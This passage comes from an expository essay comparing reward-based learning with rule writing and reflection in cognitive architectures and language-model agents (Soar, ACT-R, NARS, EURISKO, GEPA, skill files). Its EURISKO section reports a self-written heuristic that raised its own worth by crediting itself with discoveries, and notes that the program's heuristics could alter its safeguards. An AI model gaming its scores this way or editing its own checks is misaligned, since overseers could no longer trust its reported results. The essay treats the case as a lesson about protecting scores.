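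Soar gained reinforcement learning in the 2000s. Nason and Laird explain in *Soar-RL* that reinforcement learning lets an agent gather statistics on the past success of its actions, and that it serves the same purpose as ACT-R's utilities. Chunking couldn't do this because it stores conclusions the agent has reached by reasoning, and a robot can't discover that one door tends to stick by reasoning from its model.

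In Laird's account, some of the agent's rules now give an operator a number that estimates the future reward expected from it. A robot approaching an object might have such rules for moving forward fast or slowly and for turning left or right, at various distances and angles. After each action, Soar adjusts the numbers much as Sarsa did for the bicycle. Other rules create the reward, in the simplest case when the robot picks up the object.

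These numbers affect a decision only when the agent's other preferences don't settle it. A designer can include a rule that rejects any move into an obstacle, so the robot avoids obstacles from the start instead of learning from collisions. Laird says this can make learning safer and much faster. When the agent rates its options in a substate, chunking can also store the ratings as rules, which supply starting values that experience then refines.

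The two kinds of learning can't always be combined, because chunking requires that the reasoning in a substate would give the same result every time. Soar doesn't build chunks from decisions based on changing numbers, since the results might change later. Laird plans to allow such chunks once an agent has enough experience to be confident that they are correct.

### A reasoner and a reward learner on the same tasks

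*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, 2023) tests whether a system that reasons towards goals could replace one that learns from reward. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a design for a general reasoner that has to work with too little knowledge and time. The paper compares ONA, a version of NARS, with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state.

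ONA stores statements, such as "moving right from this square leads to that one", along with two numbers. The first, frequency, is the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The second, confidence, depends on the amount of evidence:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here $w^+$ is the supporting evidence, $w$ is all the evidence, and $k$ is usually 1. If a move has worked once in three tries, its frequency is 0.33 and its confidence is 0.75. If it has worked ten times in 30, the frequency is the same but the confidence rises to 0.97, and the next observation changes the belief less. ONA reasons backwards from a goal, using these statements to find what would achieve it. When it had no suggestion, the experimenters made it act at random.

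The comparison covered seven simple tasks from a standard collection, with ten runs of 100,000 steps for each method. Q-learning received the full reward from each task, while ONA received only a message when it completed the task.

Q-learning did better than ONA at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird, in which a bird must pass through gaps between pipes. ONA did better on the versions of Frozen Lake, in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. Its advantage was clearest on slippery ice, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that NARS could be a viable substitute for reinforcement learning on such tasks, particularly when the results of actions are uncertain.

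A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern is that Q-learning received more information than ONA on the tasks where ONA lost. In the standard versions of those tasks, cliff and taxi, the reward includes penalties for particular mistakes, such as falling off the cliff, and ONA never received that information. In Frozen Lake, where ONA won, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which gives Q-learning no more information than ONA received.

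Q-learning's failure on slippery ice probably wasn't due to learning from reward either. The researchers used one group of settings for all the tasks, with random exploration that faded quickly. An agent that hasn't reached the goal by then may never do so. They acknowledge that other settings might have helped, but consider it a point in ONA's favour that it needs less tuning, since it reduces its own exploration as its predictions improve. That is a fair practical advantage. (In Flappy Bird, Q-learning had a handicap. The researchers added its two distances together, so different situations could look identical, and it still won.)

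In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole*, Eberding (2022) used a task better suited to a reasoner. The learners had to balance a pole on a moving cart under one group of settings, then under changed settings, and then under the original ones again. Only NARS performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, which suggests it had kept its earlier knowledge.

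ONA supports the weak claim, and it comes closer to the strong claim than the contrastive robot arm did. It checks whether it has met the goal, and its frequencies measure how often a prediction came true, not how good an attempt was. But the tasks are small, and the evidence doesn't extend to anything like a robot arm or a bicycle.

### Whether reward is indispensable

Soar and ACT-R both rely on explicit goals and rules, and both also learn numerical values from reward. But for many years Soar learned only by chunking, and in that time it solved puzzles, worked through syllogisms and did part of the work of configuring computers. It did not need reward for those tasks, where a programmer could accurately describe what each operator would do.

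The sticking door is different because the robot has to learn to avoid it from the outcomes of its own attempts. One attempt isn't enough, since even the better door may stick occasionally, so the robot needs a record of how often each choice has worked. ONA's frequencies could provide this record without a designer's reward function, and so could the older ACT-R estimates, which needed only a goal check and a clock.

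A sceptic who counts a goal check as a reward could also call this a record of reward, since without discounting, the expected reward of a choice then equals its chance of success. But a reward learner and a reasoner store different things. A reward learner's value estimate combines what an action does with how desirable the result is, so it stops being useful when the goal changes. A reasoner's prediction that the door sticks one time in three remains useful whichever room the robot is trying to reach.

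Soar can also learn about the door from episodic memory, an ordered record of past situations. Laird lists agents that learned to evaluate operators by looking back over what they had done. The robot could recall its last 30 trips, count the times each door stuck, and form a rule. That is learning by reasoning about attempts, as the strong claim requires. But it takes more work than keeping a running average, because the robot has to suspect the door before it knows what to count, and retrieving old episodes gets slower as memory fills. A running average needs one number per rule and one line of arithmetic per trip, and it works even if nobody has thought of a reason for the failures.

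For choices like this, then, reward seems convenient and not indispensable. The case for it is stronger in fine control, such as how hard to grip a cup, where an agent may have no statement to reason from and can only adjust a quantity and see what happens. None of these experiments tested that. The air traffic model, for example, issued commands to press keys and move its eyes, and never had to learn how to move a finger. (Whether human movement skills begin as stated rules at all is a separate question.)

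This evidence best supports the middle claim. In ACT-R, the agent compiles its own rules from instructions, and the scores help it choose among them. However, compilation only shortens what the instructions already contain, so ACT-R does not show that an agent can write a good heuristic it was not given.

### Where the first rules come from

Both architectures depend on starting knowledge. Brasoveanu and Dotlacil (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Production-Based Cognitive Models*, complain that ACT-R and Soar models require a great deal of hand coding. The programmer has to specify the basic steps and how the agent selects and orders them. Reinforcement learning can take over some of the work of specifying selection and order, so reward is also a convenience for the programmer.

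Language models may be able to do some of the rule writing. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules. The models draw on a knowledge base about Soar programming, including how to write rules that propose, prefer and apply operators. The University of Michigan's Soar group lists other recent work, including a 2025 paper by Wray, Kirk and Laird on getting language models to write problem specifications for cognitive systems, and another on using design patterns from cognitive architectures in language-model agents. It also lists a system by Zhou and colleagues that combines Soar with deep reinforcement learning to decide when a self-driving car should change lanes, so some newer hybrids still use reward.

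Soar's substates include a description of why the agent got stuck, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains, and this would be useful in such agents. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of what the two traditions have in common, likewise reports that Soar records a tie, a conflict and a missing option as different types of impasse. An agent could pass the description to a language model, ask for a rule that resolves the impasse, and let chunking store the result.

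The agent would then need some way to test the rule. A language model can produce a plausible rule about doors that is wrong for this building, and chunking would store its consequences just as it would those of a correct rule. Laird and colleagues chose a fixed learning mechanism for Soar partly for simplicity. A Soar agent builds each chunk automatically, without evaluating whether to build it, whereas programs such as Douglas Lenat's EURISKO deliberately devised changes to their own rules.

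## Agents that write and revise their own heuristics

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, stored each of its heuristics as a record that other heuristics could read and change. Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. It made fewer interesting discoveries as its concepts moved further from those he had written the heuristics for. Lenat concluded that a program that discovers new concepts also needs new heuristics for working with them.

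Every concept and heuristic in EURISKO had a number called its worth. The program kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and favoured those that involved items of high worth. A heuristic gained worth when it contributed to a valuable discovery. If a heuristic had fired many times and rarely helped, the program could use another heuristic to propose a narrower version, which then had to gain worth by contributing to discoveries itself. This is close to the middle claim, because the program wrote rules and used scores to choose among them.

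EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for the war game Traveller. Lenat used them to win a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. He looked through the program's results as it ran and steered it away from bad ideas, and he gave himself more than half the credit.

In a 1983 paper, Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. In a form of reward hacking, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. EURISKO's heuristics could change any part of the program, including ordinary safeguards, so Lenat moved some of the code into a protected layer. Scores that only select among heuristics therefore need as much protection from the agent as a reward signal does.

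Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that AM worked largely because its concepts were short programs in a language close to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. In most subjects, a small blind change to a rule produces nonsense. A language model can make better changes because it can read the record of a failed attempt and propose advice that addresses the failure.

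### Learning from attempts in words

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives with each task. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, leaves the model's weights alone. It begins with a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. Try. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on three training tasks, recording the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
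2. Reflect. A language model reads these records, the scores and any text that the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error message. It works out which instructions helped and which did harm.
3. Rewrite. The same model writes a new prompt, which should include any specialised facts and general strategies that the attempts revealed.
4. Test. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

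When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If a system uses several prompts for different stages, GEPA revises them in turn.

GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three validation tasks, prompt B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and prompt C scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A has the highest average, but B is best on the third task and may contain a lesson that A lacks. GEPA drops C, which is best on no task, then picks A, which is best on two tasks, two times in three and B one time in three. The remaining prompts form a Pareto set, in which no prompt is at least as good as another on every task and better on some. Across four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared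 with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

One example comes from a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", where summary_1 summarizes the first search's results. GEPA's version is more than a page long and includes instructions to find documents the first search missed and to avoid merely paraphrasing the question. It also covers a common case, in which the summary describes a small parish but the question asks about the wider region. The query should then name the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". These are conscious heuristics in the sense used here, because they are in the model's prompt when it writes each query.

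### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training language models with reward. GRPO makes a group of attempts at each task and compares each score with the group's average. If 3 attempts out of 12 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. It then changes the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely.

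Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The scores below are percentages on test tasks:

| Task | Original model | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (obeying exact instructions about the output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
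| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

According to the abstract, GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO used 24,000. IFBench was also the benchmark where GEPA improved least on the original model.

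The comparison isn't quite fair to GRPO, mainly because GEPA received more information. On HotpotQA, the evaluation listed the relevant documents that the system had still to find. That is closer to a correction than to a score, and GRPO received only the number. Agrawal and colleagues describe similar text feedback for HoVer, IFBench and PUPA, but none for the two sets of mathematics problems. On those, GEPA led by less than a point on one and lost by six on the other. (Six points on AIME is about two problems out of 30, so neither result says much by itself.)

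GRPO also learned from fairly few attempts. According to the paper, recent work with GRPO typically uses up to hundreds of thousands. In the main comparison, GRPO trained a small set of additional weights rather than the whole model, although training the whole model on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The researchers tried several settings by hand. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update, which may mean that the weights changed only 25 times in 500 steps.

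The count of attempts favours GRPO because it includes GEPA's validation tests but not GRPO's. GRPO's 24,000 attempts (500 steps of 48) were all for training, although it also ran validation tests to decide when to stop. Most of GEPA's attempts were validation tests, and it needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best results.

The experiment shows that revising the prompt is probably the better first step for someone with a few hundred examples, a limit of a few thousand attempts and an evaluator that can return reasons with its verdicts. It doesn't show that GEPA learns more from the same information, or that GRPO would still perform worse after ten times as much training.

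Another advantage of written advice is that other models can use it. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Outsiders can't run GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini because its weights are not public.

### Why words can teach more than a score

Suppose an answer has to satisfy five instructions. If the evaluator reports only whether the answer satisfied all of them, each attempt provides at most one bit of information. If the evaluator lists which instructions the answer satisfied, there are 32 possible reports, so each attempt provides up to five bits. The list also helps locate the mistake. GRPO assigns the same score to every word of an answer, so locating the mistake requires comparing many attempts.

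The record of the attempt gives the agent more information. If a search for a parish's population failed and the missing document was about the archipelago, a language model can see the likely mistake and write a rule about searching wider regions after one case. This is credit assignment by explanation, which is how Soar learned a rule from one search. But Soar's explanations followed from its model of its own actions, while a language model's explanation draws on general knowledge from its earlier training, some of it with reward, and may be wrong. The new rule could also help with this question but hurt performance on many others. The agent can't tell this from reading the rule, so it has to try the rule on other tasks and count the successes.

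### Choosing which advice to keep

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, separated the writing of advice from the testing of it. They ran a search similar to GEPA's on five sets of tasks, with a 9-billion-parameter model both attempting the tasks and revising the prompt. In most versions, the model wrote five new prompts in each round, and the program tried each one on three examples and kept the best if it beat the old prompt. The average gains on test tasks included:

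| What the model saw when writing | How the search chose a new prompt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts only | Tested all five | 8.0 |
| Whatever attempts came up | Tested all five | 3.6 |
| Whatever attempts came up | A language model picked one, then tested it | 2.2 |
| No attempts | Tested all five | 4.5 |
| No attempts | Took the first without this test | 1.4 |

The last two rows are the most useful here. A model that had seen no attempts wrote fairly helpful advice, provided the program tested it. Without the quick test, most of the gain disappeared. Even in the last row, the search scored each new prompt on a larger set of examples and returned the best one, so no row shows what happens without selection by score.

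The 8.0 in the first row comes mostly from one set of mathematics problems, where the gain was 33.7 points. The other four sets averaged 1.5. Part of the large gain might come from advice that led the model to finish sooner, since answers over the length limit counted as wrong. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per set of tasks, so the order of the rows could change if the searches were repeated.

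The score also determines whether revisions make the advice better or worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score but kept its method of reflection, so that the program looked for prompts that made a model do worse while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to the instructions about answer format. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of giving an answer.

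A good validation score doesn't guarantee good advice. A variant of GEPA combines prompts from different lines of revision. With Qwen3 8B on IFBench, it selected a system that scored 28.2% on the test, below the original model's 36.9%. The test used kinds of instructions that weren't in the validation set.

### Skill files by people and by models

Many agents now use skill files, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and worked examples, that an agent can open when a task calls for them. (The name is a little confusing, since such a file contains heuristics, and whether the agent has the skill depends on what it does with them.)

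*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these files on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and office work, with a program checking each result. Files written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a language model and the software that lets it act, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 9.7, perhaps because the models' training already covered more of the mathematics. The average may overstate the benefit, since Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference.

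For three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own files before attempting each task. It then scored lower than it did with no files, by 8.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bad advice accounts for only part of this deficit. In some cases the agent used a file whose advice was wrong but written with confidence, while in others it never found the file, or spent effort on writing that it needed for the task. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which human files raised scores by a similar amount, 16.2 points, but the agent's own files lowered them by only 1.3.

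The agents in this experiment wrote advice before they had any experience of the task, and used it untested. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) also tested methods that allowed revision. Agents succeeded 16.9% of the time with no skill files and 11.5% with files they wrote in one go. Revising the files after each task, using the agent's own feedback, raised this to 12.8%, and revising them after a batch of tasks raised it to 16.2%, still no better than having no files. The two best methods, at 22.1% and 20.9%, repeatedly revised the files based on the results of attempts. The better one used feedback from a teacher.

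A model given detailed feedback can write better instructions than people do. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes files of instructions for checking and correcting finished work. The model started with no files and wrote its own after reading its failures and a grader's comments on each item. These files raised its score on new tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, more than the human-written files did. The best results came from letting the model revise the human-written files, so the two sources of advice seem to complement each other.

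Some evidence suggests that a model can also do part of the checking. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes CoEvoSkills, in which one component writes skill files and another checks them, and the checks improve along with the files. Neither component sees the content of the real tests. Untested files lowered scores, but *VISE* (2026) reports that using CoEvoSkills files scored about ten points higher than having no files in each of two evaluations on SkillsBench tasks.

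The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) finds that in such systems, collections with stronger checks on new files usually beat those that accept whatever the agent proposes. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) describes the process as a search filtered by validation scores, in which more rounds don't bring steady improvement.

### The cost of a reliable score

Selecting advice by score works only if the score is accurate enough to distinguish good advice from luck. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA and three other methods with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than those in the original GEPA experiments. The agents attempted 97 banking tasks and 89 programming tasks, eight times each, with two kinds of surrounding software. Depending on the software, GEPA changed the average success rate by +0.8 or −0.8 points on the banking tasks and by +2.7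 or −1.8 points on the programming tasks. Each search cost about $1,600 to $2,400.

One reason may be that the validation sets were small. The banking set had 20 tasks. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and tries each task once, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

or about ten points, which is more than any of the four methods gained. A search that keeps the best of many versions will then often keep a lucky one. With 300 validation tasks, as GEPA had for HotpotQA, the standard error falls to less than three points, but testing each new prompt takes 300 attempts. This is why most of GEPA's attempts went on validation. The middle claim leaves only one job for scores, but that job can use most of the budget.

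Wang and colleagues also found that all 16 final agents solved some tasks that the original agent never had and failed at others that it used to solve. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points, but it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover must be chance. *VISE* reports a method that fully solved 50 tasks in each of two evaluations, but nine of the tasks solved in the first were replaced by nine others in the second. But a new instruction can also interfere with something the agent already did well, and an average can hide this.

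The content of the advice also mattered. The researchers took two changes from each of eight final agents and added each change to the original agent. In 15 of 16 cases, the change helped more than a generic reminder to check tools and verify results. With one kind of software, the reminder lowered the success rate on programming tasks from 69.9% to 65.7%. This fits the explanation that words help by providing information the model lacks, since "verify your results" contains none.

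After this analysis, Wang and colleagues designed a revised method that did better, gaining between 3.5 and 7.9 points in the four settings. Among other changes, it broke ties in favour of versions that had lost fewer tasks, and based each revision on a specific pattern in the agent's behaviour. The researchers had already studied the older methods' results on these benchmarks, so the improvement still needs testing on others.

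### Training the writer of the advice

If reflection is itself a skill, an agent could learn it from reward. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, used one copy of a small language model to act and another to reflect. The actor attempted a few tasks, once each, in a simulated house or a small grid world. The reflector then read what had happened and rewrote the actor's instructions for the next group of tasks.

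To train the reflector, they had it write several sets of instructions for each group, replayed the same tasks with each set, and used the success rates as rewards for GRPO. Then they tested it on kinds of task that weren't in its training. One was to find an object, cool it and put it somewhere. The actor succeeded 13.3% of the time with the initial instructions, 42.4% with the best instructions from an untrained reflector, and 49.2% with the best from a trained one. (Each run kept whichever of ten versions scored best on a fixed set of tasks, so luck inflates the last two figures a little.) The trained reflector did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

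This result partly supports the middle claim and partly counts against it. Most of the improvement on the cooling task came from a reflector with no special training, and that part required scores only for selection. The remaining seven points came from using reward to change how the model writes heuristics, which the middle claim excludes. The benefits of training also did not transfer reliably to other environments. A reflector trained on grid worlds with five tasks at a time beat the untrained model on four of six household tasks, but one trained with three at a time did worse than the untrained model on all six.

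### Revising prompts and weights together

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, used the same attempts at problems to improve both a model's prompt and its weights. In each round, the model tries problems under several prompts. The researchers rank the prompts by success rate and use the ranking to update a rating for each, as in chess, because the problems and weights keep changing and raw scores from different rounds aren't comparable. A language model then reads the attempts made under the best prompt and writes a revised version of that prompt. At intervals, it also combines the strengths of several prompts.

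Meanwhile, reinforcement learning updates the weights by comparing each attempt with others under the same prompt. A success counts as 1 minus the success rate under its prompt. If a problem's success rate is 75% under prompt A and 25% under prompt B, a success counts as 0.25 under A and 0.75 under B. A success therefore contributes less to the weight update when a good prompt already made it likely.

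Combining reinforcement learning with prompt revision raised the AIME 2025 success rate of DeepSeek-v3.1, a large open model, from 56.3% with reinforcement learning alone to 60.6%. When the model trained on older AIME problems and took a harder test, the combination reached 45.1%, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone. On questions that required web searches, another model improved from 44.2% to 48.6%. The combination also beat prompt revision alone in all these settings.

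That last result counts against the middle claim. If scores were needed only to select among written heuristics, training the weights as well should have added nothing. The prompts that the method found suggest why the training helped. One recommends considering Möbius inversion, a technique from number theory, for sums over pairs of numbers with no common factor. The model still has to carry out pages of algebra without a mistake, and a sentence in a prompt can't do much to help with that. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge that a prompt can state from the skill of using it reliably, which they leave to the weights. GRPO's slight lead over GEPA on AIME fits this distinction. On HotpotQA, by contrast, the model could already write a search query and mainly needed to know what to search for.

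## How much of a language model's skill comes from reward

A language model that improves by reading advice, as the one in GEPA did, already knows a great deal from its earlier training. If reward during that training taught it to understand and use advice, then written heuristics haven't replaced reward.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. Prediction of text. A language model assigns probabilities to text and produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains. It first practises predicting the next token in an enormous amount of mostly human writing. The result is a base model.
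2. Imitation of demonstrations. The model does the same with worked examples of good answers. A primer from PyTorch compares this to training a chess program on Magnus Carlsen's games, which would make Carlsen's ability its ceiling.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, and their scores change its weights. In mathematics and programming, the score is typically 1 if a program confirms the answer and 0 if not. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, calls this the major new stage of 2025 and says that models spontaneously develop strategies in it that look like reasoning.

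Prediction and imitation training give the model the right next token at every position, so it learns from corrections. Only reinforcement learning trains it on scores, and researchers disagree about how much skill that stage adds.

### Allowing many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

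$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Take two invented problems, A and B:

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After reward training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is 15 times as good with one attempt. But the base model solves more with 128 attempts, because training has made the model much better at A and removed its small chance of solving B.

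Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also plausibly have produced the trained models' successful reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning.

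Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved seven of these on AIME, and they found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. This is evidence against lucky guessing, but six problems is a small sample. Luck is less of a concern in the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

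Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, did enlarge the range of problems that a model could solve. But it also makes it harder to tell where a skill came from. One of the programming models in the study had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reward, before its own reward training began. Its score before that training therefore already included some skill that DeepSeek-R1 may have learned from reward.

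The result is also weaker evidence against reward than it first seems, because a skill, as defined at the start, is a reliable ability. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts doesn't have the skill of solving it, unless something can pick out the good attempt. If reward training raises the rate to 60%, it has supplied most of what a user would call skill, even if the model could already produce every line of reasoning it uses.

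### Abilities that seem to be missing

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training models with reward for longer. It reports that the trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Steven Byrnes, the critic of *Reward is enough*, points out in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts. He also offers another explanation for the base model's failures.

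Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is $0.1^{20}$, or one in a hundred billion billion, so in practice nobody will see it succeed. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model finishes 36% of the time. The ability looks new, although the model could already perform every step. Byrnes says he only skimmed the paper, but his arithmetic shows that, on long tasks, pass@k can't distinguish a model that lacks a necessary idea from one that has them all but makes frequent mistakes.

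*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested a small model on a behaviour that it produced only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only complete success was rewarded, but dense rewards, which gave partial credit, raised the rate to nearly 50%. On a reasoning problem, growing rewards for each correct step raised the base model's success rate above 90%.

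The sparse reward failed because the base model so rarely succeeded. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, if a method compares attempts in groups of eight, as GRPO might, about 96% of groups will contain no success, and the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. But the experiment shows only that reward can make a rare behaviour common, not that it can create an absent one, because the base model already had a 72% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts. The dense reward is also partly a correction, since rewarding each correct step requires knowing the steps.

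There is also a theoretical reason to expect reward training to work poorly when the base model is weak. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can check only final outcomes may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model. Here again, the model has to succeed by chance before reward can reinforce the success, and it is mostly training on text prediction that makes such a success likely.

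A model might also improve without a score, just by becoming more confident in the answers it already favours. Researchers call this sharpening. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 66%, 24% and 11%, after rounding. If the most common answer is right, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 66% without anyone checking its answers, but if the second is right, the rate falls from 30% to 24%.

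In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning both to sharpen models and to reward them for correct answers. On mathematics problems, sharpening was unstable and helped only a little, while rewarding correct answers worked much better. Their models had only three or four billion parameters. However, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* cites work by Karan and Du in which careful sampling from a sharpened base model matched or beat reinforcement learning. That method doesn't change the model's weights and uses more computation for each answer, so it may avoid the instability.

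The argument continued in June, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answered Yue and colleagues in its title, and in October, when *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) appeared with the subtitle "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

None of these experiments tests the weak, middle or strong claim directly. If Yue and colleagues are right, reward selects among things the model can already do. This resembles the middle claim, except that reward selects among whole attempts by changing the weights, and the model never writes down a heuristic that could be kept or discarded.

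### Mostly imitation, or not enough reward

Byrnes argues that imitation, which he takes to include text prediction, still explains far more of what language models can do than reward does. He accepts that reward training matters a great deal in practice.

Byrnes first argues that a model gets much less information from reward than from predicting text. When a model has given the next token a probability of one in four, seeing that token provides two bits, more than the model can get from a pass or fail on a whole attempt of 10,000 tokens. He estimates that even if half of all training computation were used for learning from reward, reward might supply only 0.01% of the information.

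He makes a similar calculation about success rates. Suppose random text would solve a problem once in $10^{100}$ attempts, a base model solves it once in 1,000, and a trained model solves it 90% of the time. Each doubling of the success rate counts as one bit, so imitation contributes 322 bits and reward about 10. These figures are invented, and most of the 322 bits come from learning to produce readable English. By this measure, learning to spell would account for more of a mathematician's ability than learning mathematics. The count is a fair answer to the view that reward built the whole model, but it doesn't show which part of training matters most for a given skill.

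Byrnes also points to the models' chains of thought, the text they write while working on a problem. Reward for the final answer does nothing to keep this text readable, so a model that got most of its ability from reward should have drifted away from ordinary language, but the models mostly haven't. A reader objected that readable text can still leave out much of the computation behind it, and that these models use language to carry their work from one step to the next. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that reward hadn't totally transformed the models, which is weaker than claiming that most of their ability comes from elsewhere.

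The most useful evidence Byrnes cites is a study of models' internal workings. It concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches heuristics for using mechanisms the base model already has, while imitating another model's reasoning adds new mechanisms. A model may learn from text how to persist, backtrack or question an assumption, but not when to do each. If this is right, reward itself adds heuristics, though the model may not be able to state them. Byrnes notes that the study is old by the field's standards and didn't use the strongest models.

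Reinforcement learning can be the better use of additional computation today even if text prediction supplied most of a model's ability. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that major gains are coming from more computation for reinforcement learning. One of Byrnes's readers asked why companies would put 20% or more of their computation into such an inefficient method. Other readers answered that companies consider how much the next unit of computation would improve a model. Text prediction has already had so much that, on one reader's figures, ten times more would remove only about 11% of the remaining reducible error.

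Seungwook Han and colleagues argued at the ICML conference in 2025 that general intelligence requires reward-based pretraining. They tested language models on simple algorithms in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning carried over poorly to them. They blame text prediction for tying reasoning to familiar material. They propose training a model with reward from the start, on artificial tasks, before moving on to natural language.

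Byrnes and Han's group could both be right, because Byrnes describes how present models got their abilities and Han's group describes what a more general model would need. Han's group judges a model by how well its skills transfer to unfamiliar problems, so the best support for their view would be a model trained with reward from scratch that transferred better than one that began with human text. Byrnes would be more impressed by reward if it built a large body of knowledge that humans don't have, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. He says he hasn't seen a language model use checkable rewards alone to master a subject far from anything people have thought about, and he regards the question as open.

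### Learning with the weights fixed

Reward can also teach an agent how to learn. Suppose an agent plays thousands of short games with two levers. In each game, a randomly chosen lever always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. The agent gets ten pulls per game. If it ignores earlier results, it averages 5. If it stays with a lever that gives a reward and switches after one that doesn't, it averages 9.5, because only the first pull can miss the reward.

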